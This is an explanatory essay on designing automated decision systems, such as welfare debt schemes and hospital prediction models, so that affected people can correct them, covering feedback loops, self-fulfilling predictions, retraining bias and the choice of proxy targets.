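# Designing automated feedback systems so that affected people can correct them

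## What an automated feedback system is and what makes it correctable

An automated feedback system repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with a target and acts to close the gap. A household thermostat is the usual example. Hospitals, insurers and welfare offices now use systems of this general kind on people. Software checks whether a claimant has met a condition, predicts which patients will need care or works out who owes money, and the institution acts on the result. Such a system can treat people wrongly for years without recording a fault. Whether anyone finds and corrects the mistake depends partly on the software and partly on the institution that runs it.

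### Three kinds of system

A welfare office that expects unemployed claimants to apply for jobs may run a *feedback system*. Each week, its software counts the applications a claimant has logged, compares the count with the required number, and cuts the next payment if the count falls short. If the online form has no place for applications made by telephone, claimants who rely on the telephone lose money every week and are pushed to make up a shortfall that does not exist.

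A *ranking system* orders people or cases so that some are served before others. For example, a hospital with 200 places in an extra nursing care programme might score all its patients and offer the places from the top of the list down. The patient ranked 201st hears nothing, not even a refusal. If a correction moves one patient into the programme, another patient loses a place.

In *delegated execution*, a system carries out a decision without a person approving each act. Collins, Redström and Rozendaal (2024), in *The Right to Contestation*, describe the case of Australia's Robodebt scheme. The welfare programme Centrelink compared benefit payments with the tax office's income records and issued debt notices for overpayments above $1,000. From 2016 the scheme ran without human oversight. Many of the debts were based only on averaged income, with no proper assessment of what the person had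 earned in the period concerned. When no official approves a notice, the recipient is likely to be the first person to examine it.

One institution can combine all three by scoring people, working down the list and sending the letters automatically. In each case, the *target* is the quantity the designers want the system to raise, lower or hold steady. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the institution cares about. For example, the hospital cares about illness, but no database records illness directly, so it may rank patients by the expected cost of their care. An *affected person* is anyone the system decides about or acts on, whether or not they use it. In the welfare office, a claimant can be left short of money by a decision that only the clerk sees on screen.

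### Stable and correctable

Suppose somebody sets an office thermostat to 21 degrees. The installer put the sensor beside the radiator, where the air is 5 degrees warmer than in the rest of the room. The heating stops when the sensor reads 21, which leaves the rest of the room at 16. Someone then opens a window and the room drops to 13. The sensor reads 18, so the heating runs until the sensor reads 21 again and the room is back at 16.

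If *r* is the set point and *b* is the amount by which the sensor reads too high, the system holds its reading at *r* and the room at *r* − *b*, which here is 21 − 5 = 16. A stronger boiler would bring the room to 16 faster, and finer switching would keep it there more exactly, but neither would change *b*.

This thermostat is *stable*, meaning it returns to its target after a disturbance, whether or not the target or the measurement is right. A log of its readings would stay close to 21, so an engineer who saw only the log would have no reason to visit. A system is *correctable* if people can change its decisions, rules and target when these prove wrong, in time and without too much effort or expense. Inspecting the thermostat alone can't show whether it is correctable, because that depends on who feels cold, whom they can tell, and who has the key to the box on the wall.

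The people in the room could get several kinds of help:

- The caretaker gives a portable heater to an occupant who complains. This is *case correction*, a changed outcome for one person, and everybody else stays at 16. If the heater happens to stand near the sensor, the boiler runs less and the others get colder still, much as an exception paid out of a fixed budget takes money from somebody else.
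- The caretaker raises the set point to 26, and the room settles at 21. This is *rule correction*: it changes the data, model, threshold or target that produced the outcome, for everyone it governs. The sensor is still wrong, though, and the remedy works only while the error stays at 5 degrees. A later caretaker who moves the sensor without knowing the history will heat the room to 26.
- The caretaker moves the sensor away from the radiator. This is rule correction too, and it removes the error itself. The old setting of 21 now produces what everyone thought it was producing.
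- The caretaker switches the heating off. That ends the faulty control, but in January it leaves the room colder than 16.

The welfare office with the faulty form has the same choices. It can restore one claimant's payment, lower the required number of applications, add a field for telephone applications, or switch off the automatic cuts. How good a remedy switching off is depends on what the system was delivering. It looks much better here than it did in the cold room, because it stops a penalty rather than a supply of heat.

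### Where the distinction comes from

Engineers and organisation theorists studied feedback long before institutions automated their decisions. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) defined feedback as control of a machine by its actual performance instead of its expected performance. His example was a lift door, which should open only if the lift has really arrived. In his earlier book, *Cybernetics* (1948), he used the house thermostat as an example of a feedback chain with no human link, and warned that a badly designed one can oscillate, sending the temperature swinging violently up and down. The thermostat by the radiator never does that, which is partly why its fault is easy to miss. Wiener's idea of "policy-feedback", in which past experience changes whole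 policies of behaviour as well as single movements, is closer to the problem. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby studied regulators that he called ultrastable. As Di Paolo (2006) explains, such a system handles frequent small disturbances in the ordinary way and reorganises itself when an occasional larger change would otherwise upset it. Even an ultrastable regulator would not help the cold office if it measured its success by the same sensor, because the reading would keep returning to 21 and nothing would prompt it to reorganise.

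Chris Argyris and Donald Schön applied the idea to organisations, again using a thermostat as the example. *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education site infed, quotes their 1978 definitions. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects errors so that it can carry on with its present policies and objectives. In double-loop learning, it corrects them by changing the underlying norms, policies and objectives. Argyris (1977), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, classed management information systems, quality control and even audits of quality control as single-loop. An institution that answers its critics by citing its audits may therefore be offering more single-loop learning. According to this theory, double-loop learning is hardest when much is at stake, although the infed profile notes that Argyris and his associates did most of the research on their models.

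Rule correction is broader than double-loop learning because it also includes some single-loop changes, such as moving the sensor. That change is single-loop by the 1978 definition because it helps meet an existing objective. But it changes the temperature for everyone in the room, which matters more to the people wearing coats than how the change is classified.

### Four conditions for real correction

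Many systems have a complaints form. In *Corrigible Goodness Under Constraint*, Swanson (2026) examines what makes such a form effective, and distinguishes systems that people can correct from systems that they can only have reviewed. The paper is a philosophical essay published on a personal website. It reports no data, and its main case, a benefits office, is hypothetical, so it is useful for its distinctions but is not evidence of how real offices behave. It gives four conditions, all of which a system must meet to be correctable.

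Somebody must be able to notice the error. In Swanson's benefits office, the signs would include repeated denials to people who look eligible, claimants dropping out when they must supply documents, and staff who keep meeting the same confusion. But an institution's own categories affect what it counts as a sign. If the file has a box for "deadline missed" and none for "in hospital that week", the office records the missed deadline as a problem with the claimant, when the problem could just as well be the deadline.

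The objection must then reach someone who has to deal with it. This does not happen if an office only records and files the complaint. It also does not happen if the complaint must go back through the process that caused it, as when a claimant who could not manage the forms has to fill in more of them to appeal.

Whoever receives an objection needs the power to change what governs the case. Swanson gives the example of a clerk who can reopen a file but cannot change the rule on documents that closed it. Claimants who reach this clerk may succeed, but the rule will keep closing other people's files. Collins and colleagues, who treat contesting a decision as a form of repair, describe a similar problem with John Deere tractors. Owners could replace a broken part themselves, but the tractor would not work until a certified technician had validated the repair with the company's software. The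 farmers had found the fault and knew how to fix it, but they had no authority over the part of the machine that controlled whether it would run.

Finally, correcting a decision must not take too long or demand too much effort. Many people with a good case will give up if an appeal requires travel, documents, expert help and several tellings of the same humiliating story. A reversal can also come too late to help, for instance after the claimant has lost the flat that the benefit was paying for. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may in theory be free to criticise a machine but do so only long after the criticism could have helped. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that people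 who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Delegated execution comes closest to this situation, because the system acts before anyone objects.

An error is corrected only if every condition is met in turn, so moderate losses at each stage compound into a large one. If, purely for illustration, four in five errors made it through each stage, the share corrected would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A well-staffed appeals desk does little good if hardly anyone notices that they have grounds to appeal. Case correction alone requires every wronged person to get through all four stages, which is why rule correction is so valuable. A single objection may be enough to correct a rule, provided it reaches somebody who can change it, and the change then covers people who never complained.

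### The objection that institutions need settled rules

Administrators can fairly reply that no office can work if every rule is always open to dispute. Applicants plan their lives around thresholds, and clerks have to be able to close a file. If an office relaxes a rule for whoever complains, confident and well-advised people will benefit most.

Swanson accepts that institutions need stable rules but objects to closure, which the paper defines as treating the present rule as beyond correction whatever the evidence. A thermostat whose set point followed each occupant's mood would be useless, but people should still be able to move its sensor if it misreads the room because it is beside the radiator. A rule can bind everyone until the people responsible for it change it for everyone, and this arguably protects equal treatment better than a series of private exceptions does. The worry about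 confident complainers applies to case correction, and it gets worse when an office refuses to offer any other kind of correction.

The reply doesn't settle how much evidence should reopen a rule, or how soon. Swanson lists the timing, threshold and level of correction among the paper's unsolved problems. The answer probably depends on how much harm a wrong decision does while it stands. Households that have budgeted around an income threshold may prefer it to change once a year, on a known date, but a fault that is stopping people's rent money has to be fixed before the annual review.

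### Where correction can enter a system's life

People can correct a system without waiting for a complaint. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) summarises a framework, which Alfrink developed with three co-authors, for AI systems that stay open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life cycle. Contesting a decision means arguing that it is wrong and should be reversed, which is different from learning how to qualify next time. The right-hand column below applies the framework's five features to the welfare office that miscounts job applications.

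| Feature | Who makes or uses it | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers create them to constrain the system | A ceiling on how much the software may take from one payment |
| Interactive controls | Staff correct or override a decision; affected people may add facts | The clerk enters telephone applications that the form left out |
| Explanations | Affected people use them to understand and contest a decision | A letter listing each application counted and the number required |
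| Intervention requests | Affected people, or others acting for them, ask for human review | An adviser asks an official to look at the cut before it takes effect |
| Tools for scrutiny | Affected people and outside bodies examine the system as a whole | Public documentation of what the form records and what it omits |

How much each feature matters depends on how far the institution has automated. Where software only advises, a clerk can override a bad recommendation before it harms the claimant. Under delegated execution, a clerk gets involved only after the software has acted, if at all, so more depends on the safeguards developers set beforehand and on how quickly a request for review can halt the action.

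An office could offer features from the table, such as overrides, clear letters and human review, and still correct only individual cases. Clerks would spend years adding the missing telephone applications by hand for each claimant. To prevent this, Alfrink pairs the features with development practices, one of which is using corrections and appeals to improve the system after launch. Without that practice, the overrides make the form look better than it is, because the people who could redesign it never see the faults that clerks have corrected.

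The practices cover the whole life of a system. Before anyone builds it, the institution anticipates its effects and decides what the system must be able to do before it goes into use. During design and data collection, the people concerned argue with the developers over how the system should represent them. They give feedback again during testing, and after launch the institution monitors for bias and misuse. Outside oversight and user education continue throughout. The framework synthesizes earlier research and was developed without a trial in a working institution, so it is more useful for identifying where people could influence a system than for showing that any of these opportunities works.

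The map does make it easy to see why late corrections are worse than early ones. Collins and colleagues observe that contestability has often been an afterthought in systems for mortgages, hiring and welfare. If a claimant had mentioned at an early design meeting that the local warehouses hire by telephone, the welfare office would only have had to add a field to a form. If the same fact first comes up in an appeal, somebody has already gone without the money, an official has to reconstruct weeks of phone calls, and the office must still find the other claimants whose calls it never counted.

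## Finding out whether the system can be stable and still wrong

A designer can look for faults like the missing telephone field before they cost anyone money. This involves tracing the loop on paper, from what the system measures, to what the institution does as a result, to how that action changes the next measurement. Most project teams can work out the first two from the specification, but the third takes more work because it depends on what people do after they receive the decision.

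Suppose the welfare office's cuts lead claimants to stop phoning the warehouses and send online applications to employers who are unlikely to hire them. The number of applications rises, the gap closes and the software makes fewer cuts. A manager who watches that number would conclude that the policy works, although the claimants are now less likely to find a job.

### Following a prediction to the patient

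In a hospital, a prediction usually affects a patient only through a clinician, so there are several steps between measurement and action. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*. The clinician may or may not take the model's recommendation into account, and then chooses a treatment. The patient receives that treatment or something else, and an outcome follows. Under delegated execution, most of these steps become one, which makes the loop easier to trace but removes the people who might have interrupted it.

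If nine in ten patients received the treatment that the model recommended, their doctors may have followed the model or chosen the same treatment without looking at the recommendation. If a patient received a different treatment, the doctor may have overridden the model, or the ward may have had no free bed. Even an accurate figure for how often doctors follow the model doesn't show which patients they make exceptions for, and exceptions for the sickest patients have different consequences from the same number of exceptions for the healthiest. Routine records may show only what treatment the patient received, so to make the feedback loop traceable later, the designer also needs to log whether the doctor reviewed the recommendation before deciding and what the doctor intended.

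The designer also has to trace where the model's inputs come from. A blood test result describes the patient, but the order for the test may mean that a doctor was already worried. A model that uses such orders can score well by repeating what staff already suspect, which does little for a patient nobody has noticed yet.

The usual measure of how well a model scores people is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the predicted outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than tossing a coin.

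An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, had an AUC of 0.62 when evaluators counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for the condition. It fell to 0.47 when they left out predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, but caution that such exclusions also change the mix of patients, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the model relied on doctors' judgment. The AUC of an updated version fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when evaluators counted only predictions made before the first relevant order for tests or antibiotics. A hospital therefore has to run this check on the version it intends to use.

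### Five ways a decision comes back

Once the designer knows what action follows a measurement, the next step is to find where that action feeds back into the system. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 papers on automated decisions and sorts the feedback loops by which part of the system the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Effect on the data |
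|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Students from a group with low admission rates stop applying | Part of the population goes missing |
| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions | The data are accurate, but the system helped to make them so |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower repays a loan and gets a higher credit score | The record may drift from what it stands for |
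| Model | Which cases the developers can learn from | A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to | Refused people go missing |
| Outcome | The event that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | The outcome partly reflects the decision |

One system can contain all five. A refused loan can change a person's finances, their credit score, the lender's training data and the willingness of people like them to apply again. Some loops also have what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial form, in which people change their behaviour, not necessarily with malice, to get a better decision. Examples include claimants who replace useful phone calls with useless online applications, and students who practise for an entrance exam without becoming better prepared for the course.

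These loops can stabilize in a state that is still bad. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, 504 of them from a group that was on average less interested in the item the platform promoted. Users who got no recommendation left, and the simulation replaced them in proportion to each group's current share. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed at that size. The figure depends on the replacement rule, so we can infer little from it about any real platform. But someone who surveyed the remaining users would find that most of them liked what they saw, because the people who didn't had left.

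Engineers call a feedback loop positive if it amplifies changes and negative if it damps them, but other writers use the same words for good and bad effects. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles and whether the state it settles in is desirable. Asking these two questions is safer for designers too. The thermostat beside the radiator is a negative feedback loop in the engineer's sense, but the temperature it maintains in the office, 16 degrees, is too cold.

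The outcome loop causes particular trouble for evaluators because they use the outcome to check the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the team withdraws life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. This prediction is *self-fulfilling*. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, a nurse makes follow-up visits, and the patient stays at home. This prediction is *self-negating*, and it looks wrong when checked against the records even though it prompted the visits that kept the patient at home.

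### A worked example: radiotherapy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how a model can harm people and still look accurate. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects and experts advise using less of it, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they continue to get the treatment, while patients with fast-growing ones no longer do.

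Fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy. In the formal version of the example, the treatment has no effect on survival in patients with slow-growing tumours. The centre is now giving radiotherapy to these patients instead of the ones it would help.

Some invented figures show what happens to the AUC. Take 100 patients with each kind of tumour:

| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats slow tumours only |
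|---|---|---|
| Slow tumour, alive at six months | 72 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Fast tumour, alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All patients, alive at six months | 122 of 200 | 102 of 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The AUC compares every survivor with every patient who died. Under the old policy there are 122 × 78 = 9,516 such pairs. In 72 × 50 = 3,600 of them, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In 72 × 28 + 50 × 50 = 4,516 pairs, both patients had the same kind of tumour and so the same score, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUC is (3,600 + 2,258) ÷ 9,516, or about 0.62. The same calculation for the new policy gives (5,040 + 2,058) ÷ 9,996, or about 0.71.

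Twenty more of every 100 patients with fast tumours now die within six months, and these deaths have raised the model's measured performance. The model ranks fast-tumour patients as likely to die, and the centre's decision made that ranking more accurate.

The centre could have used the tumour data to set a good policy. If it had treated only the patients with fast tumours, survival would have stayed at 72 and 50, half the patients would have avoided the side effects, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.62.

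### What a change in AUC can reveal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its treatment threshold *self-fulfilling* if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They call the model *harmful* to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. The radiotherapy model is both. A self-fulfilling model can also do good, since the first definition concerns only the AUC.

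The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one feature with two possible values, such as a slow or a fast tumour. There is one treatment and one outcome, which may or may not occur in either group. Before the model was introduced, clinicians treated everybody or nobody. Now they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold that separates the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

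Under these assumptions, exactly one group's treatment changes. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, or at least no less likely, there are two cases. If clinicians used to treat everybody, the low-scoring group loses the treatment and has the outcome less often or just as often. If they used to treat nobody, the high-scoring group gains the treatment and has the outcome more often or just as often. In both cases, the gap between the groups widens or stays the same, so the AUC can't fall and the model is self-fulfilling. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the gap narrows and the AUC falls. If it makes the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, the model may or may not be self-fulfilling.

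The rule for harm is simpler. The model harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping them or gives them one that makes them worse. Neither rule depends on how well the model ranked patients before deployment, so a high AUC in a validation study, even one at another hospital, doesn't guarantee that using the model will help anyone.

An evaluator can combine the rules to work out what a change in AUC means:

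| What the model predicts | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; clinicians treat those likely to do well | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; clinicians treat those at high risk | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

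The radiotherapy centre is in the top row. For an example from the bottom row, suppose nobody takes a heart drug, and 30 of every 100 high-risk patients and 10 of every 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. A model identifies the high-risk group, and doctors prescribe them the drug, which halves their rate to 15 in 100. If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdraws any model whose AUC drops would withdraw this one, and the high-risk group's heart attack rate would rise again.

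Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the models' AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that this pattern can arise under ordinary conditions, but they used no patient data, so they can't show how often it has occurred in hospitals.

Real hospitals seldom fit the assumptions. Tumour growth is a continuous quantity, and doctors have usually been treating some patients and not others. Treatment may then change for several groups at once, and the AUC could rise because one group is doing better, because another is doing worse, or both. It can also fall because the model works poorly on new patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave the more complicated settings to future work. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model did damage when a hospital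 deployed it without a proper evaluation. Even with these limits on the table, AUC is not a safe measure to rely on, because it can rise while more patients die.

### What unchanged calibration means

An evaluator who gives up on AUC might turn to *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent chance of an outcome go on to have it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated before launch and is still calibrated a year later has made no difference to the outcome it predicts, however reassuring its calibration sounds.

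A model that was calibrated on the old data gives each group a prediction equal to that group's old rate. If it is still calibrated, the same prediction also equals the group's new rate. The two rates must therefore be equal, which can happen only if the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment had no effect on them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions.

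That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose the radiotherapy centre uses the model to predict death and treats only the high-risk patients, who have fast tumours. The patients with slow tumours lose a treatment that wasn't helping them live longer. Survival stays the same in both groups, the model stays calibrated, and 100 people avoid the side effects. The theorem holds, but it applies only to the outcome that the model predicts. The designer therefore has good reason to write down the expected benefit before launch. Unchanged calibration is a sign of failure if the promise was fewer deaths, but it is what success would look like if the promise was the same number of deaths with less treatment.

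When calibration breaks, the direction of the error matters. The radiotherapy model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50 per cent chance of survival, but only 30 per cent survived. The heart model gave high-risk patients a 30 per cent chance of a heart attack, but only 15 per cent had one. Comparing each group's results with its predictions would distinguish these errors, provided nothing else changed at the same time, whereas reporting only that calibration has worsened would not.

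### How retraining can undo a success

When calibration worsens, developers usually retrain the model on recent data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when they do this without allowing for the actions that the old score prompted, a practice the paper calls naive updating.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40 per cent risk of an emergency admission, and a clinic treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent. The first model predicts 40 per cent for the group, so the clinic treats them. The treatment halves their risk, and 20 per cent are admitted. Developers retrain the model on that year's records, and it now predicts 20 per cent. The clinic stops the treatment, and the risk returns to 40 per cent. After the next retraining, the prediction is 40 per cent again and the clinic resumes treatment.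 Each new prediction is accurate for the previous year but wrong for the year in which the clinic uses it.

The first model estimates the risk of patients with certain characteristics, while the second estimates the risk of the same patients when clinicians have seen the first score and acted on it. Once the second model replaces the first, clinicians no longer see that score. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, and a model retrained on the results underestimates how dangerous the drug is.

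Scores can settle if clinicians respond gradually. Suppose care increases in proportion to the score, so that a patient with an untreated risk of 40 per cent ends up with a risk of 0.4 × (1 − score). Successive models give scores of 40, 24, 30.4, 27.8 and 28.9 per cent, approaching about 28.6. Liley and colleagues prove that there is exactly one resting point for smooth responses like this one. Whether the scores reach it depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to the score. In this example, each extra point of score lowers the resulting risk by 0.4 points. If each extra point lowered the risk by one point or more at the resting point, the scores would end up alternating between two values, unless they started at the resting point.

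A model is stable when it correctly predicts the results of its own use. It will then pass every test of accuracy, and retraining won't change it. But Liley and colleagues give a counterexample in which the same resources, used differently, could prevent more of the bad outcomes.

Naive updating can also mislead people who are choosing between models. In one simulated case, a crude model with only two levels of risk missed the true risk by 12.4 percentage points on average. A more refined model would have missed by 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the scores, but it missed by 19.7 points once clinicians were acting on the crude model's scores. A manager who compared 12.4 with 19.7 would have kept the crude model.

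When a hospital refuses treatment to patients with low scores, retraining the model can make the refusal permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO and they die. The retrained model then predicts a zero per cent chance for later patients with the same condition. ECMO might improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital's records could never show this, because nobody in the group receives the treatment.

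The clinic treats people with bad predictions, and when this works, the next score rates similar people's risk as too low to justify treatment. The ECMO hospital instead treats people with good predictions, and the next score looks right when the patients it refuses do badly. Developers can avoid both errors by modelling the effect of treatment, or by keeping a holdout group of randomly chosen people for whom nobody uses the score.

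### Monitoring a model that changes its own results

Many suppliers have no plan to look for any of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Regulators that do call for monitoring may call for the wrong kind. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European guidance focused mostly on predictive performance, on which the radiotherapy centre would have scored well.

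In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured how much successful treatment can distort such monitoring. They altered the data for a published hospital model to simulate clinicians treating more of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUC dropped, although the model hadn't changed. In further simulations, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes the model flags in advance) look about 40 per cent worse than it was, and positive predictive value (the share of alerts followed by a bad outcome) look about 65 per cent worse.

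They correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, and 20 of them deteriorate. One alert in five appears to have been right. But 80 of the flagged patients received extra treatment because of the alert, which lowered each one's chance of deteriorating by 25 percentage points and so prevented about 20 cases. Without the model, about 40 of the 100 would have deteriorated, so the true figure is about two in five.

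The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of 25 points. That estimate must come from a trial or from a careful analysis of past treatment, and nobody can fully test whether such an analysis has missed some other difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also applies only when the outcome is yes-or-no, each patient gets one prediction, and the model influences clinicians only through alerts.

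To correct the accuracy figure, Ansari and colleagues estimate the model's effect on the outcome, which may matter more to patients than the corrected accuracy. They multiply the effect of treatment on the people who get it now by the share of patients who get it, then subtract the same product for the old policy. In the radiotherapy example, the old policy prevented 10 deaths per 100 patients overall and the new one prevents none, so the model's effect is 10 extra deaths per 100 patients. This harm is visible in the estimate even if AUC improves.

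Watching whether patients do better after launch is a poor substitute for modelling. Outcomes can improve because of the season or another change in practice, and they can fail to improve because clinicians ignore the model or have no effective treatment to offer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others.

A designer may also want to know whether an outcome loop exists at all before training a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random while collecting the data and then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. For the simplest case they derive the minimum number of people for each group:

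*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) ÷ (2*d*²)

Here *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. If the outcome follows one prediction 40 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time, each group needs about 40 people. If the rates are 40 and 38 per cent, each group needs about 4,570. These numbers are low, because a test of exactly the minimum size would miss a real effect about half the time. The method also assumes that a prediction affects everybody in the same way, so a benefit to some people could cancel out harm to others.

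Few hospitals could ethically give patients a random prediction of death if it might change their care. The formula is still useful where the experiment can't be run, because it can be used to check whether a planned pilot is too small to detect a loop. If a pilot with 200 people in each group found no effect, that would be very weak evidence against a difference of two percentage points.

### Warning signs

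Some signs of trouble are visible in the design, and others appear only once the system is running.

- **The system gives help to people with good predictions and withholds it from people with bad ones.** The designer should ask what the records would show if a refused person would have benefited. If everyone in that person's group gets a refusal, the records will show nothing.
- **The action can move the measure of success directly.** The welfare office can raise its count of applications without helping anyone to find work, so it needs a second measure that claimants and staff have no reason to adjust, such as whether people are in work six months later.
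- **Staff activity is among the strongest inputs.** If test orders, extra observations or specialist visits drive the score, evaluators should repeat the test on patients about whom nobody had yet raised a concern.
- **The AUC rises after launch, although nobody has changed the model.** Someone should list which groups gained or lost treatment and compare their outcomes with the rates before launch.
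- **A retrained model gives much lower risks to people who have been getting extra help.** Before switching, developers can run both versions on the same records and count how many people would lose that help. A score that goes up and down with each update deserves the same check.
- **A group's share of applicants or users shrinks.** The system's own data can't distinguish people who no longer need the service from people who have given up on it, so somebody has to go and ask them.

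## Choosing the target with the people the system will act on

Many of the faults described so far began when someone chose the wrong target to predict or count, such as job applications instead of jobs. An institution chooses the target before launch, when mistakes are easiest to fix, so this is the first chance to correct a system. The people it will act on often know things about a proposed target that its designers don't.

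Ranking systems make the choice harder, because nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ allocation in the UK, announced that children would often go to the top of the waiting list for hearts from adult donors. Until then, children had ranked behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), the change followed pressure from doctors and families, and NHSBT expects it to increase child heart transplants by a third. The rule doesn't add hearts, so some adults will wait longer, and they are hard to consult because nobody can say in advance who they will be.

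### Ranking the sick by what they cost

A proxy can put the wrong people at the top of a list even if the model predicts it perfectly. A well-known example is a commercial score that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted what a patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, which lowered their scores.

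Suppose two people have the same heart disease. One sees a specialist every month, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and their care costs $7,000. A model that predicted both costs exactly would still rank the second person lower for extra help, which would go to the person who already had a specialist.

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the people who received the extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity in illness would raise that share to 46.5 per cent. They also worked with the company that made the score to change its target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. At a given score, this cut the excess chronic illness among Black patients by 84 per cent. That result came from patient records, so it shows that the new target ranked people better, but not how many got help as a result.

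The paper has since become standard teaching on the choice of target. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, include it in the reader for a university data science course. Its effect on patients is much harder to trace. Anyone who had skipped treatment because they couldn't get to it could have spotted the original mistake without statistics, and told the designers that a low bill is not a sign of good health.

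### A decade of argument over kidneys

*Voices in the Code* (David Robinson, 2022) describes how Americans argued for ten years about the target of their kidney ranking before they changed it. The national system, run by the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), could give a young donor's kidney to an older patient with few years to live. It could also give an elderly donor's kidney to a young patient, who would then often need another transplant. Robinson calls this waste "a moral and legal problem" in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

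UNOS began rewriting the rules in 2003. The early proposals focused on *life years from transplant* (LYFT), which is a patient's predicted survival with a new kidney minus their predicted survival without one. Ranking patients by this difference would get the most years of life out of the available kidneys. It would also push older patients down the list however long they had waited, since a 60-year-old usually has fewer years to gain than a 30-year-old. Critics argued that every patient on the list deserved a fair chance of a kidney. Federal officials later questioned whether a draft that matched donors and patients by age amounted to age discrimination.

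Under the compromise, the best 20 per cent of kidneys go first to the 20 per cent of patients who, according to a formula, would live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still counts heavily in allocating the rest. The rules also improved access for patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. In a presentation for Optum Health Education, Gentry points out that the debate took ten years even though the participants had decided not to deal with geographic inequality.

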